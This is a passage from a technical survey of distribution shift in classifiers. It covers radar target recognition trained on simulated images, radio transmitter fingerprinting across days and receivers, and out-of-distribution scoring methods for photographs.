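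A partly filled library is still better on average than one with nothing at the test angle. If all 40 types are equally common, overall accuracy at 60° is 0.75 × 68.6 + 0.25 × 9.0 = 53.7%, compared with 22.4% when the library has nothing at that angle. But a user who checks the system only on the vehicles in the library sees 68.6% accuracy and has no reason to suspect that it recognises the rest only 9.0% of the time.

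Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the study doesn't report any confidence values, so it is unclear whether a confidence threshold would have caught some of them. The random seed hardly affects the results, but the choice of missing types does. At the widest gap, accuracy for the missing types ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%. The effect had the same direction with every seed, but its exact size is uncertain because the study used only three pairs of angles and one way of grouping the vehicles.

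### Training on other backgrounds

If the background misleads the network, developers can vary it during training so that it no longer predicts the class. Geng and colleagues did this with real clutter from the MSTAR flights. They cut the recordings into 1,159 patches of ground without target vehicles, chose 175 showing features such as small buildings, trees, roads and parking lots, and divided these into separate pools for training and testing. They then replaced the ground around each vehicle, pixel by pixel. Networks trained only on the original images did noticeably worse on the new backgrounds; Shaya gives their accuracy as 50 to 60%. Networks trained on varied backgrounds handled the new ones.

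The method is sensible, but the test is easier than a real change of scene. Both pools come from the same radar and the same flights, and pasting new ground around a vehicle doesn't put it in a building's shadow or overlay it with a tree's echo. Those effects are common in the factory and woodland images of ATRNet-STAR, but no one has yet reported results for pasted backgrounds on that dataset.

Removing the background is simpler. Shaya's vehicle-only networks lose 0.6 points of accuracy on MSTAR and 3.5 points on ATRNet-STAR when the scenes stay the same, but gain 8 points when the scenes change. That is worthwhile for a system that will operate in unfamiliar places, though the resulting accuracy of 30.8% is still far too low to act on. The result also depends on knowing where the vehicle is, because Shaya placed the squares using the annotators' boxes. A system in use would first need a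 detector to find the vehicle, and that detector would also have to work in unfamiliar scenes.

The official baselines offer some support for training networks to separate vehicle and ground. HDANet, an earlier design from the same laboratory, was the most accurate of the ten in new scenes, at 33.6%. It learns to outline the vehicle as an additional task. In woodland it reached 27.6%, while ConvNeXt and SARATR-X were below 5%. HDANet is less accurate than ConvNeXt when the scenes stay the same (89.1% against 96.0%) and when the depression angle changes (32.9% against 43.1%), so reducing reliance on the background evidently does not solve the problem of a change in angle.

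### Deferring to an analyst

Shaya proposes, but hasn't tested, a rule for handling angle gaps without improving the network. The system has the depression angle of each new image and the angles in its library, so it can compute the gap for every candidate type and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. The rule's advantage is that it uses the flight data and doesn't depend on the network detecting a problem.

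How well the rule works depends on which types count as candidates. If the system checks only the type that the network has named, the rule fails in the case it was meant to catch. Nearly all the wrong names at 60° belong to types with library images at that angle, so the gap for the named type is zero and the system accepts the answer. If every type in the library is a candidate, the rule catches these errors, but a single type with no images at 60° is enough to make it defer every image at that angle, including those of the 30 types that the network recognises 68.6% of the time. Checking only the network's highest-scoring types would be a compromise, but the missing types have had their scores pushed down and may not be among them. Perhaps the most useful version would keep the network's answer and add a warning that lists the vehicles with no library images near that angle. The analyst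 could then judge whether any of them is likely to be in the area.

The threshold is also hard to set. The 2° gap in the standard MSTAR test does no visible harm, while a 15° gap in ATRNet-STAR lowers accuracy by tens of percentage points. ATRNet-STAR's angles come in steps of 15°, so the dataset can't be used to find where between 2° and 15° accuracy starts to fall. Simulated images could fill some of the gaps, but they differ from measured ones in ways that cause other problems.

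The direction from which the radar sees the vehicle is harder to handle than the depression angle because it depends on which way the vehicle is facing, which flight data don't include. A system has to estimate it from the image, and Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates can be ambiguous. Yet gaps in direction are at least as harmful as gaps in depression angle. With training views limited to a 60° sector, the best of their ten networks got 29.0% on the other directions. For a type of vehicle that is in no library, there is no gap to compute, so a system would need a detector that uses the image itself to reject vehicles of unknown type.

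## Training on simulated radar images

Measured images of military vehicles are scarce because someone has to fly a radar past each vehicle and view it from every side. Armies can rarely arrange that for foreign equipment, and even their own tanks change in appearance when turrets turn, doors open or crews remove fuel barrels. Developers can instead compute images from a 3D model of the vehicle, which lets them choose every angle and label the images correctly without manual work. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article from the US defence information centre DSIAC, notes that simulation also brings assumptions into the data. A classifier trained only on simulated images therefore faces a covariate shift from its first day of use.

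### From a 3D model to a radar image

The French company Scalian DS develops two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, and has tested both as sources of training data with funding from the French defence ministry. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes how Salsa, the newer simulator, works.

The 3D model is a mesh of flat facets, each with a material that determines how it reflects radio waves. Salsa sends a dense bundle of rays at the vehicle from the radar's direction and follows each ray as it bounces off the vehicle and the ground, like light off a mirror. At the last facet it computes the strength and phase of the wave that returns to the radar. Echoes that fall in the same pixel add up as waves:

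s = Σ A_k exp(−2πi L_k / λ),

where A_k is the strength of echo k, L_k is the length of its path out and back, and λ is the wavelength. Two equally strong echoes cancel if their paths differ by half a wavelength. At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres, so moving one reflecting part 0.8 centimetres towards the radar can turn a bright pixel dark. Small errors in a 3D model therefore matter much more in radar images than in photographs.

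Salsa then blurs this idealised picture, the "source image", to the radar's resolution and adds thermal noise to make an image that the radar could have produced. A real SAR combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent along its flight path, but Salsa traces rays only from the midpoint of the path. This saves a great deal of time but leaves out some effects, such as shadows that change gradually during the pass.

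A single graphics card produces 21,600 simulated images in about 7 minutes with one ray per square centimetre. Using one ray per square millimetre takes 7 hours and doesn't improve recognition. With only one ray per 1,000 square centimetres, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the images drops from 85% to 42%, because the rays miss too much of the vehicle's shape.

MOCEM, which is more than twenty years old, instead searches the mesh for arrangements of facets that return strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners formed by two or three surfaces. It computes each echo from a formula.

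### Errors in the simulated images

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles in MOCEM using 3D models from the internet, and compared the models with photographs of the real vehicles. The ZIL-131 truck model was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch or rear bumper. The bulldozer's blade was raised, although it had rested on the ground during the measurements. The turrets of the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun pointed the wrong way, and a log strapped to the back of the ZSU-23-4 was modelled as metal. Some parts of the BTR-60 personnel carrier model were too high, which created corner echoes that the measured images do not contain. Camus and his co-authors deliberately left these errors in because an army would seldom have exact models of the vehicles it wants to recognise.

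In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap between simulated and measured images to three causes. The first is that simulators simplify. The other two would remain even with a perfect simulator, because developers know only part of what is on the ground and vehicles of the same type vary.

The ground is another source of error. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, point out that simulators usually model the ground as one uniform rough surface, so the simulated clutter differs from real clutter in brightness and graininess. The ground also changes the vehicle's echo. A pulse can bounce off the ground onto the side of the vehicle and return from there, and the strength of that echo depends on how rough the ground is. Engineers call this coupling.

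Some researchers try to correct the images after simulation. In *A Frequency-Coupled Latent Space Facilitates Synthetic-to-Measured SAR Image Translation*, Liao, Wang and colleagues found that simulated images contain too much coarse and medium-scale structure. They trained a network on pairs of simulated and measured images to make simulated images look more like measured ones. This approach requires measured images, which developers lack for the vehicles they most need to simulate. In their 2022 study, Camus and colleagues reported that a translation network they had tried earlier failed on vehicle types absent from its training data.

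### A favourable test

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) in 2019 so that researchers could directly study the gap between simulated and measured radar images. It contains 1,345 pairs of images covering ten vehicle types, each pair with a measured and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The usual test uses 806 pairs at depression angles of 14° to 16° for training and 539 pairs at 17° for testing.

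In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and correctly classified almost 95% of the measured images. They used several general-purpose methods for making networks less sensitive to details, such as adding noise to the training images, and averaged the outputs of several networks.

Camus and colleagues argue that SAMPLE makes the task unusually easy. Its developers built 3D models of the individual vehicles the radar had recorded, using notes and photographs from the flights to match their equipment. The images cover only directions between 10° and 80°, which leaves out views from straight ahead and the side. The developers also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. This would be impossible in practice, because finding the counterpart requires knowing which vehicle is in the image.

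To test how much this helped, Camus and colleagues undid the alignment and added measured images of other individual T-72s and BMP-2s, which SAMPLE's 3D models do not match exactly. The best of Inkawhich's methods then reached 66% accuracy. Later papers from the group compare this with the 95%, but that figure comes from several networks together, while the 66% is an average for single networks. Single networks using the same method had scored 89.5% on the original test, so the fair comparison is a loss of 23 points. Without random shifts of the training images, the method scored only 47% instead of 66%, so alignment evidently accounts for part of the difficulty. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining loss is due to the added vehicles.

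The same methods did even worse when Camus and colleagues trained them on the MOCEM images and tested them on MSTAR vehicles seen from all directions. A combination that had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20%, or 31% with random shifts. Training went smoothly in every case, so a developer without measured images would have had no warning.

### Training on randomised images

Camus and colleagues responded with a training method called ADASCA, which uses domain randomisation. In this technique from robotics, developers vary the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones probably fall within the range. Unlike reweighting, it can therefore help with conditions that the original training images lack.

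Each training step of the 2022 version works as follows:

1. The program takes a simulated vehicle and draws random conditions for it. The resolution varies between about 0.2 and 0.35 metres, the ground's reflectivity varies by a factor of about 30, and the strength of the thermal noise varies by a factor of 10. The vehicle moves by up to 5 pixels in each direction, and the program erases a random half of its brightest points.
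2. From these values it computes a radar image x.
3. It changes x slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, a technique called adversarial training. If ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, the altered image is x + ε∇L/‖∇L‖, where ε limits the total size of the change.
4. It adjusts the network to give the correct label for the altered image.

The network trains on a different version of each image every time, so it can't rely on details that a small change would destroy. To classify a measured image, the system makes 20 randomly shifted copies, passes each one through several separately trained networks and averages all the class probabilities. The 2026 study used five networks, which gives 100 predictions per image.

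In 2022 this method reached 75.3% on the 3,203 images of the standard MSTAR test. Camus and colleagues then removed its parts one after another. Each row of the table includes the removals in the rows above it.

| Version | Accuracy on MSTAR (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.3 |
| No shifted copies when classifying | 74.2 |
| One network instead of ten | 73.4 |
| Smaller network | 66.7 |
| No adversarial training | 50.5 |
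| No random conditions except position | 25.5 to 43.1 |
| No random position | 19.3 to 23.5 |

Adversarial training and the random conditions contribute most of the gain, while averaging contributes only 2 points. The exact shares depend on the order in which the components are removed. The ranges in the last two rows come from different choices of a fixed clutter level. The higher figures come from a level close to that of the real MSTAR clutter, which a developer without measured images would have had to guess.

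### From 75% to 88%

In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) compared the two simulators using the same 3D models and training method. The 2026 study used only Salsa.

| Year | Simulated training images | Accuracy on MSTAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM | 75.3 |
| 2025 | MOCEM, finer source images | 80.6 |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86.4 |
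| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9 |
| 2026 | Salsa, nine ground surfaces | 87 |

The three studies have comparable test conditions. All use the same measured images, taken at a depression angle of 15°, and simulate the vehicles at 16°, 17° and 18° in half-degree steps around the full circle. Each uses one 3D model from the internet per vehicle type. The training details differ somewhat, including the number of networks averaged, but nothing suggests that the test became easier.

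Two lower figures often cited alongside these do not belong in the series. The first, an early result of 65% mentioned in the 2026 study by Camus and colleagues, is for ships. It comes from *Classification of Ships Using Real and Simulated Data* (2016), in which Ødegaard, Knapskog and colleagues concluded that MOCEM images can help in training a network to classify real ones. The second, almost 71% on MSTAR, comes from a 2025 conference paper by Delhommé and colleagues, who also trained on MOCEM images. It was published three years after the 75.3% result, so accuracy did not rise steadily from 65% through 71% to 88%.

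Salsa's accuracy is nearly 6 points higher than MOCEM's, a large enough difference to suggest that the way a simulator finds echoes matters. The gain from combining them is less certain. It amounts to about 50 of the 3,203 images, and in 2022 groups of ten networks trained in the same way ranged in accuracy from 74.4% to 76.2%. Salsa with varied ground surfaces does almost as well as the combination.

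Most of the remaining errors in 2025 were plausible. The networks misclassified 20% of the T-72 images as the T-62, another tank of similar size. If the two count as one class, accuracy rises from 87.9% to 92.1%.

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images get about 99% on this test, but their training images show the same individual vehicles on the same grass. A network trained with ADASCA can't have learned MSTAR's background shortcut, because its training clutter was random. In 2022 Camus and colleagues also trained an older type of network on measured images that included only one individual T-72. It recognised that tank 93% of the time and other T-72s 72% of the time. ADASCA, with no measured images, reached 77% for the T-72s. For the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, the older network scored 68% on individuals missing from its training images, compared with 80% for ADASCA. The networks differ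 as well as the data, so these results don't prove that simulated images are better for training, but they do suggest that the 99% is a poor guide to accuracy on vehicles that nobody has measured.

ADASCA has also worked for finding vehicles in larger scenes. In 2024 Camus and colleagues pasted simulated vehicles into measured MSTAR backgrounds, trained two detectors on the resulting images and tested them on measured vehicles. Because a detector could have succeeded by spotting traces of the pasting, they also tested on patchworks of original MSTAR images, in which every vehicle kept its original background. The better detector reached an average precision of 98% on the patchworks, under a lenient rule for how closely its boxes had to match the vehicles. Average precision combines the share of vehicles found with the share of detections that are correct. The patchworks contained no trees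 or buildings, so they were easier than a normal scene.

### The ground under the vehicle

Salsa's speed allowed Camus and colleagues to measure how much the coupling between vehicle and ground matters. They simulated the full set of 21,600 images eleven times, changing only the coupling. One set had no coupling, one had coupling with perfectly flat ground, and nine had coupling with rough ground. They trained three networks on each of the ten sets with coupling and tested them on MSTAR.

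Accuracy was 77.9% without coupling, 79.4% with a flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with the rough grounds. Compared with the best ground, leaving out the coupling lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and assuming a flat surface lowered it by 7. The choice of rough surface changed accuracy by up to 4 points. Soil moisture made little difference.

The nine rough surfaces differ in the height and spacing of their bumps. The table lists the accuracies, in percent, by typical slope.

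| Typical slope | Closely spaced bumps (12 cm) | Widely spaced bumps (30 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 84.5 | 82.3 |
| 9.4% | 85.5 | 83.4 |
| 14.1% | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| 21.2% | – | 85.6 |
| 28.3% | – | 85.5 |
| 37.7% | – | 85.9 |

Closely spaced bumps did better at every slope where both spacings were available, so slope alone does not determine the result. A developer could not have picked the best surface in advance, because identifying it requires the measured test images.

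Camus and colleagues avoid having to choose one surface by extending domain randomisation to the ground. Each time the training program selects an image, it picks one of the nine surfaces at random. Individual networks trained this way averaged 86.5% on MSTAR, the same as with the best single surface, and five networks combined reached 87%.

Testing on MSTAR can't show whether this makes a network robust to different kinds of ground, because its vehicles apparently all stood in the same field. Camus and colleagues therefore simulated the test images too, on new surfaces, and altered them adversarially to imitate the gap between simulation and measurement. Networks trained on one kind of surface scored 93.0% on that kind and about 3.7 points lower on the others. Networks trained on all nine kinds averaged 93.6%. This supports the method, but the training and test images come from the same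 simulator and the same family of random surfaces, and they contain no bushes, walls or trees.

### How far one measured test set reaches

The 87% accuracy shows that simulated images can contain enough of a vehicle's real signature to tell ten types apart, even when the 3D models are inaccurate. Accuracy elsewhere is harder to predict because MSTAR covers only one radar, the simulation copied that radar's resolution and noise level, and the simulated depression angles come within 1° of the test angle. The test also contains no inputs from new classes, which a user in the field would often encounter.

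Repeated use of one test set can also favour methods that happen to suit it. The 2026 study used MSTAR accuracy as one of its two criteria for choosing the ray density. That choice had little effect, but the group has worked with the same 3,203 images since 2022 and has had many opportunities to make similar choices.

A blind test on new data would address this concern. Camus and colleagues (2025) report one, using images of different vehicles measured by a different radar. The team that simulated the training images and trained the networks had never seen the test images, and the results were "similar". This is potentially stronger evidence than any of the MSTAR scores, but outsiders can't judge it because the paper doesn't include an accuracy figure, the number of vehicles or a description of the scenes.

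Camus and colleagues conclude from their experience that measured images are more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the classifier than for training. Shaya's experiment with gaps in viewing angle suggests another reason to be cautious about mixing measured and simulated images. If developers had measured images of some vehicles and simulated only the missing ones, a network could learn that any image that looks measured shows a vehicle from the first group. Every image is measured in use, so the network would tend to mistake vehicles that were simulated in training for vehicles in that group. Simulating every vehicle, as Camus and colleagues do, removes that cue.

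## Identifying radio transmitters on a later day

Two WiFi devices of the same model can send the same message and still produce slightly different signals, because their components are never quite identical. Radio fingerprinting uses these differences to identify individual transmitters. Its main application is security, since an intruder can copy a device's network address or steal its password but can't easily reproduce the flaws in its amplifier. Developers who control the devices can easily label the training data, because they know which device was transmitting. But a network that makes almost no mistakes on signals recorded the same day as its training data may do no better than guessing on signals recorded the next day.

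Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020), in *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, trace a transmitter's fingerprint to imperfections in its hardware. A transmitter encodes its message in the strengths of two waves of the same frequency, which should be a quarter of a cycle apart. In a real device the spacing is not exact, and the two waves are amplified slightly differently. The converter that turns digital values into voltages has steps of uneven size, and the power amplifier flattens the peaks of a strong signal. Cekic and colleagues trained a network to recognise 19 WiFi devices from the preamble, a fixed 16-microsecond sequence at the start of each packet. On clean indoor recordings, the network identified 99.6% of packets correctly.

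### The path as a shortcut

A signal usually reaches the receiver along several paths, some direct and some reflected from walls or furniture. Engineers call their combined effect the channel. At each frequency f, the received signal is

Y(f) = H(f) X_i(f) + N(f),

where X_i(f) is the signal from transmitter i, including its imperfections, H(f) is the channel and N(f) is noise. Suppose a reflection is as strong as the direct signal but travels 15 metres farther. It arrives 50 nanoseconds later, and the two cancel at frequencies spaced 20 MHz apart. A WiFi signal 20 MHz wide then has one gap, or null, in its spectrum. If someone moves the device so that the difference between the paths changes by 6 centimetres, about half a wavelength at 2.4 GHz, the null shifts by roughly 10 MHz.

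As long as nothing moves, each device has its own channel response H(f), which can identify it far more clearly than the flaws in its amplifier. A classifier can then use the channel as a shortcut, like the clutter in MSTAR. A held-out test set from the same day contains the same channels, so it doesn't reveal the problem. By a later day, the devices, the furniture or the people in the room have moved, which changes the channels and causes a covariate shift.

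### How much accuracy a new day costs

In *Deep Complex Networks for Protocol-Agnostic Radio Frequency Device Fingerprinting in the Wild*, Agadakos and colleagues (2019) used recordings that a separate team had made over 13 days, mostly of phones, laptops and tablets in ordinary use. When the training and test signals came from the same day, their main network identified 72% of signals from 100 devices indoors and 63% outdoors. When it was trained on one day and tested on another, it identified 10% of signals from 50 devices, where guessing would give 2%. Training on two days and testing on a third gave 21% for 65 devices.

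The tests also differed in the number of training signals per device, with 800 in the same-day tests, 100 in the test with one training day and 218 in the test with two. The smaller training set may therefore explain some of the fall to 10%, and the additional signals, rather than the second day, may explain some of the recovery to 21%.

Cekic and colleagues isolated the effect of the channel a year later. They applied simulated channels, each with seven paths of random strength, to their clean recordings. Each device had its own fixed channel for each simulated day. A network trained on one day scored 98% on further signals from that day and 5.8% on signals from another day. With 19 devices, guessing gives 5.3%, so the network had learned almost nothing that carried over to another day. This test is severe because each device's channel never changes during the day, so the network can use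 it to identify the device. But measured signals have shown similar losses. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2021), in *WiSig*, cite an experiment with 20 radios in which a change of channel lowered accuracy from 85% to 9%.

Carrier frequency is another shortcut a classifier can learn. A transmitter's oscillator is always slightly off its nominal frequency, and the error changes by a few parts per million with each degree of temperature. When Cekic and colleagues gave each device a different offset on each simulated day and kept the channel the same, accuracy on a new day was 9.7%. The receiver can measure and correct the offset because parts of the preamble repeat, and the offset rotates the phase by a fixed amount from one repetition to the next. This correction restored accuracy to 96.4%.

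### Training with artificial channels

Channel augmentation means multiplying each training signal by randomly generated channels G(f), so that the network trains on G(f)H(f)X_i(f) for many different G. Cekic and colleagues made 20 versions of each training signal. They used the same set of artificial channels for every device, because otherwise the network could have learned to tell devices apart by those channels too. To classify a packet, they made 100 versions of it, each with a different random channel, and added up the network's probabilities across all the versions.

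With one training day, augmentation raised accuracy on a new day from 5.8% to 47.8%. It could not remove the shortcut completely because G(f)H(f) is zero wherever H(f) is zero, so every version of a device's signal keeps the nulls of its original channel. Recordings from a second day add a second real channel for each device, with nulls in other places. The table gives accuracies on a new day, in percent, for networks trained with augmentation. The total number of original training signals stayed the same, so the gains come from their variety.

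| Simulated training days | New channel | New channel and new frequency offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | – |
| 2 | 71.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 79.7 | – |
| 5 | – | 49.4 |
| 10 | 97.7 | 77.8 |
| 20 | – | 90.1 |

Recordings from many days are not enough by themselves. When both the channel and the frequency varied, a network trained on 20 days without augmentation or correction still scored about 5%, presumably because it could memorise 20 combinations of the two per device as easily as one. Correcting the frequency and augmenting only the channel worked best, scoring 89.0% with 10 days of training data and 91.4% with 20, but that is a lot of days to record every device before the system can recognise it.

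### Removing the channel from the signal

Equalisation tries to undo the channel's effect on the signal. The WiFi preamble includes a training sequence prescribed by the standard, so the receiver can compare it with what arrived, estimate the channel's frequency response H(f), and divide the signal by the estimate. Ordinary receivers do this to read the message. For fingerprinting, the drawback is that the estimate also includes distortions from the transmitter itself, so dividing by it can remove part of the fingerprint.

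If P(f) is the ideal training sequence, H(f) is the channel, and D_i(f) is the factor by which transmitter i's imperfections change the signal, then the receiver gets H(f)D_i(f)P(f), ignoring noise. It divides this by P(f) and uses the result, H(f)D_i(f), as its estimate of the channel. Dividing the received training sequence by this estimate gives P(f), which is the same for every device. In another part of the packet, the imperfections may have a different factor, D_i′(f), and dividing by the estimate leaves D_i′(f)/D_i(f) times the ideal signal. This removes the channel, but also any effect of the imperfections that is the same in both parts. Noise also causes errors in the channel estimate, and an error too small to matter for reading the message can be larger than what remains of the fingerprint.

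Cekic and colleagues found that equalisation was 26.5 percentage points less accurate than augmentation, even with 20 training days. They say this is because the errors left after equalisation swamp the fingerprint. They also cite earlier work in which equalisation improved accuracy on a different day but lowered it on the same day. The same-day loss is consistent with equalisation removing part of the fingerprint, but doesn't prove it, because equalisation also removes the channel effects that had been inflating the same-day score.

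Equalisation did better on WiSig, a public collection of signals from 174 WiFi transmitters that Hanna and colleagues recorded with 41 receivers on four days in March 2021. It reduced the loss of accuracy between days to a small drop. The radios sat in a fixed grid about a metre apart, mostly in direct view of one another, and the signals were strong, so the channel was probably easy to estimate.

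He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, avoid estimating the channel. They divide the signal at each frequency by the signal at a neighbouring one:

Y(f₁)/Y(f₂) ≈ X_i(f₁)/X_i(f₂).

The division cancels the channel because the channel is nearly the same at both frequencies. In simulations with strong signals, the accuracy of a network trained on these ratios varied by less than 1.6 points across four types of channel. A network trained on raw signals lost more than 45 points when the delays and strengths of the paths changed. The division must also cancel any imperfection that varies slowly with frequency, such as the response of a transmitter's filter. The simulated transmitters had no such filters, so the simulations could not show the effect of losing that information.

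### Switching the radios off and on

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, found that restarting the radios contributes to the loss of accuracy between days, which researchers had mostly blamed on the channel. They connected six transmitters, one at a time, to a receiver by cable, which excludes reflections. In one experiment they made 13 rounds of short recordings over three days and restarted both radios after every recording. A network trained on some rounds and tested on another averaged between 30% and 60% accuracy, and adding more training rounds did not help. In a second experiment they recorded each transmitter for three days without a break, and a network trained on some segments and tested on others was about 99% accurate.

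AlHazbi and colleagues conclude that a restart changes the fingerprint, probably by resetting the radios' internal parameters. The first experiment supports this well. The 99% figure is harder to interpret because each transmitter had only one recording. Anything that stayed constant throughout a recording, such as the radios' startup settings, would identify the transmitter even if it weren't a lasting property of the hardware. The researchers always restarted both the transmitter and the receiver, so the results don't show which one caused the change. All seven radios were the same programmable laboratory model, and ordinary WiFi devices may behave differently.

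Their remedy is to average over more of the signal. They plot 100,000 samples by the strengths of the two component waves, count how many fall in each cell of a grid, and give the resulting picture to an image classifier. Over a wireless link in a house, this raised accuracy from about 45% to 85%. The method needs a tenth of a second of signal, about 6,000 times the length of a WiFi preamble. The 85% comes from training on nearly all of the 12 rounds, which were spread over four days. The training data therefore usually included rounds from the day of the test, so the 85% is not strictly a result for a later day.

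### Changing the receiver

Receivers have imperfections of their own, so a network learns to recognise transmitters as one particular receiver records them. He and colleagues extend the signal model to

r = G(H(T_i(x))) + w,

where x is the ideal signal, T_i the effect of transmitter i, H the channel, G the receiver and w the noise. (This G has nothing to do with the artificial channels above.) They simulated 12 transmitters and three receivers. Their network, trained on signals from the first receiver, scored 96.8% there, 69.2% on the second and 57.9% on the third, with the same type of channel throughout. The division that cancels the channel does not cancel the receiver's distortion.

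To correct for a new receiver, the researchers send a known signal by cable from one high-quality transmitter to the old and new receivers. They pair recordings whose phases agree to within 1°, then train a small network to convert the new receiver's output into what the old one would have produced. The original classifier is unchanged. Each new receiver requires 800 matched pairs: 500 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. A recording lasts 16 microseconds, so the 800 pairs contain less than 13 milliseconds of signal from each receiver. This signal doesn't have to come from any of the 12 transmitters that the system identifies. After this correction, accuracy was at least 90% for both new receivers and all four types of channel when the signal was about 250 times as strong as the noise.

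That is very little data, but the simulation suits the method. Each simulated receiver distorts every sample independently of earlier ones, and the correcting network also works on one sample at a time. Filters in a real receiver mix neighbouring samples, and such a network cannot undo that mixing. The method also needs recordings from the old receiver. He and colleagues mention breakdowns as one reason for replacing receivers, but someone would have to record the known signal before the receiver broke down. A more demanding trial would resemble the one in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), where a person carried each device along two routes at 2 metres per second while real receivers of three types recorded its signal.

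In *Physics-Informed Structure Anchoring With Capture-Aware Prototype Calibration for Cross-Environment RF Fingerprinting*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach on measured signals from ten WiFi transmitters and a receiver with four antennas. They doubt that any method can fully separate a transmitter's identity from its surroundings, so they adjust the decisions in each new environment. The network first assigns provisional labels to a batch of unlabelled signals. For each recording session, the program then computes typical features for each transmitter and uses them to correct the network's scores. The average F1 score across transmitters was 0.926. F1 combines the share of a transmitter's signals that the system finds with the share of its attributions to that transmitter that are correct.

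This calibration works without labels or a cable, but it needs a batch of signals from the new environment before it can classify any of them. It also assumes that the batch contains about the same number of signals from each transmitter, which was true in the test. In a real network, some devices send far more than others and some are silent, so the calibration would tend to attribute some signals from busy devices to quiet ones.

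## Scoring unfamiliar inputs: the methods tested on photographs

Calibration can help a network recognise known transmitters in a new place, but it can't supply the right answer for an unknown device or a vehicle missing from the reference library. The system needs to detect from the input itself that the device or vehicle is unfamiliar. Researchers have developed most methods for this on photographs, which are cheap to collect and available in large public sets.

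Many of these methods use a trained classifier without changing it. The classifier first converts an image x into a list of numbers h(x), called features, typically 512 to 2,048 in total. It then computes a score f_k(x), called a logit, for each class k as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. An OOD score can use the logits, the features or both, and a higher OOD score means a less familiar input.

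### Scores based on the logits

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence:

S(x) = 1 − max p_k(x).

It relies on the fact that classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. It has no settings to tune and doesn't need the training data.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, makes two changes before taking the maximum. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature:

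p_k(x; T) = exp(f_k(x)/T) / [exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)].

At a temperature of 1, confidence depends mainly on the gap between the two highest logits. At a very high temperature it depends on how far the highest logit lies above the average of all the logits. ODIN also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest probability:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ log max p_k(x; T)),

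where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This step tends to raise the confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so it moves the two groups further apart.

Dividing the logits by the temperature doesn't recover the information that softmax discards. Suppose one image has the logits (10, 2, 1) and another has (3, −5, −6). The second set is the first with 7 subtracted from each number, so at a temperature of 1 both images have a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or 99.95%. Their confidences are also equal at any other temperature.

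The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −T log[exp(f_1(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)].

With T = 1, the first image has an energy of about −10 and the second about −3, so the second counts as less familiar. The logarithm of the confidence equals the highest logit plus the energy, and the overall level of the logits cancels in that sum.

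Energy's weakness is that ordinary training doesn't control it. Adding 7 to all the logits of a training image changes neither its probabilities nor the training error, so training doesn't force familiar images to have low energy. Many networks give them low energy anyway, but not all do. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases, and tested it on photographs of flowers. The AUROC was 41.5% with MSP and 40.4% with energy. Both are worse than guessing because the network was usually more confident about flowers than about apple leaves.

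### Distances between features

A second group of scores measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared form is

S(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

μ_c is the average of the features over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The formula treats each class as an elliptical cloud and measures distance in units of the cloud's width in that direction. For example, if a network has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image 2 units from the class average scores (2/2)² = 1 if the difference is in the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it is in the second. The second score is higher because a deviation in a direction where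 training images hardly vary is stronger evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) caution in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the features of deep networks may not form clouds of this kind. Mahalanobis distance did well on small images but was at first unstable on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Scaling each image's list of features to length 1 later solved much of this problem, according to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

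The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. The detector stores the features of all the training images, scaled to length 1. For a new image, it finds the distance to the k-th closest stored point, where k might be 1, 10 or 100. Rainey and colleagues set the threshold at the distance that 1% of reference images exceed. The drawback is that the stored points for ImageNet take up 10.5 gigabytes, at 2,048 features per image and 4 bytes per feature, and the detector has to search them for every new image.

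### Training with outlier examples

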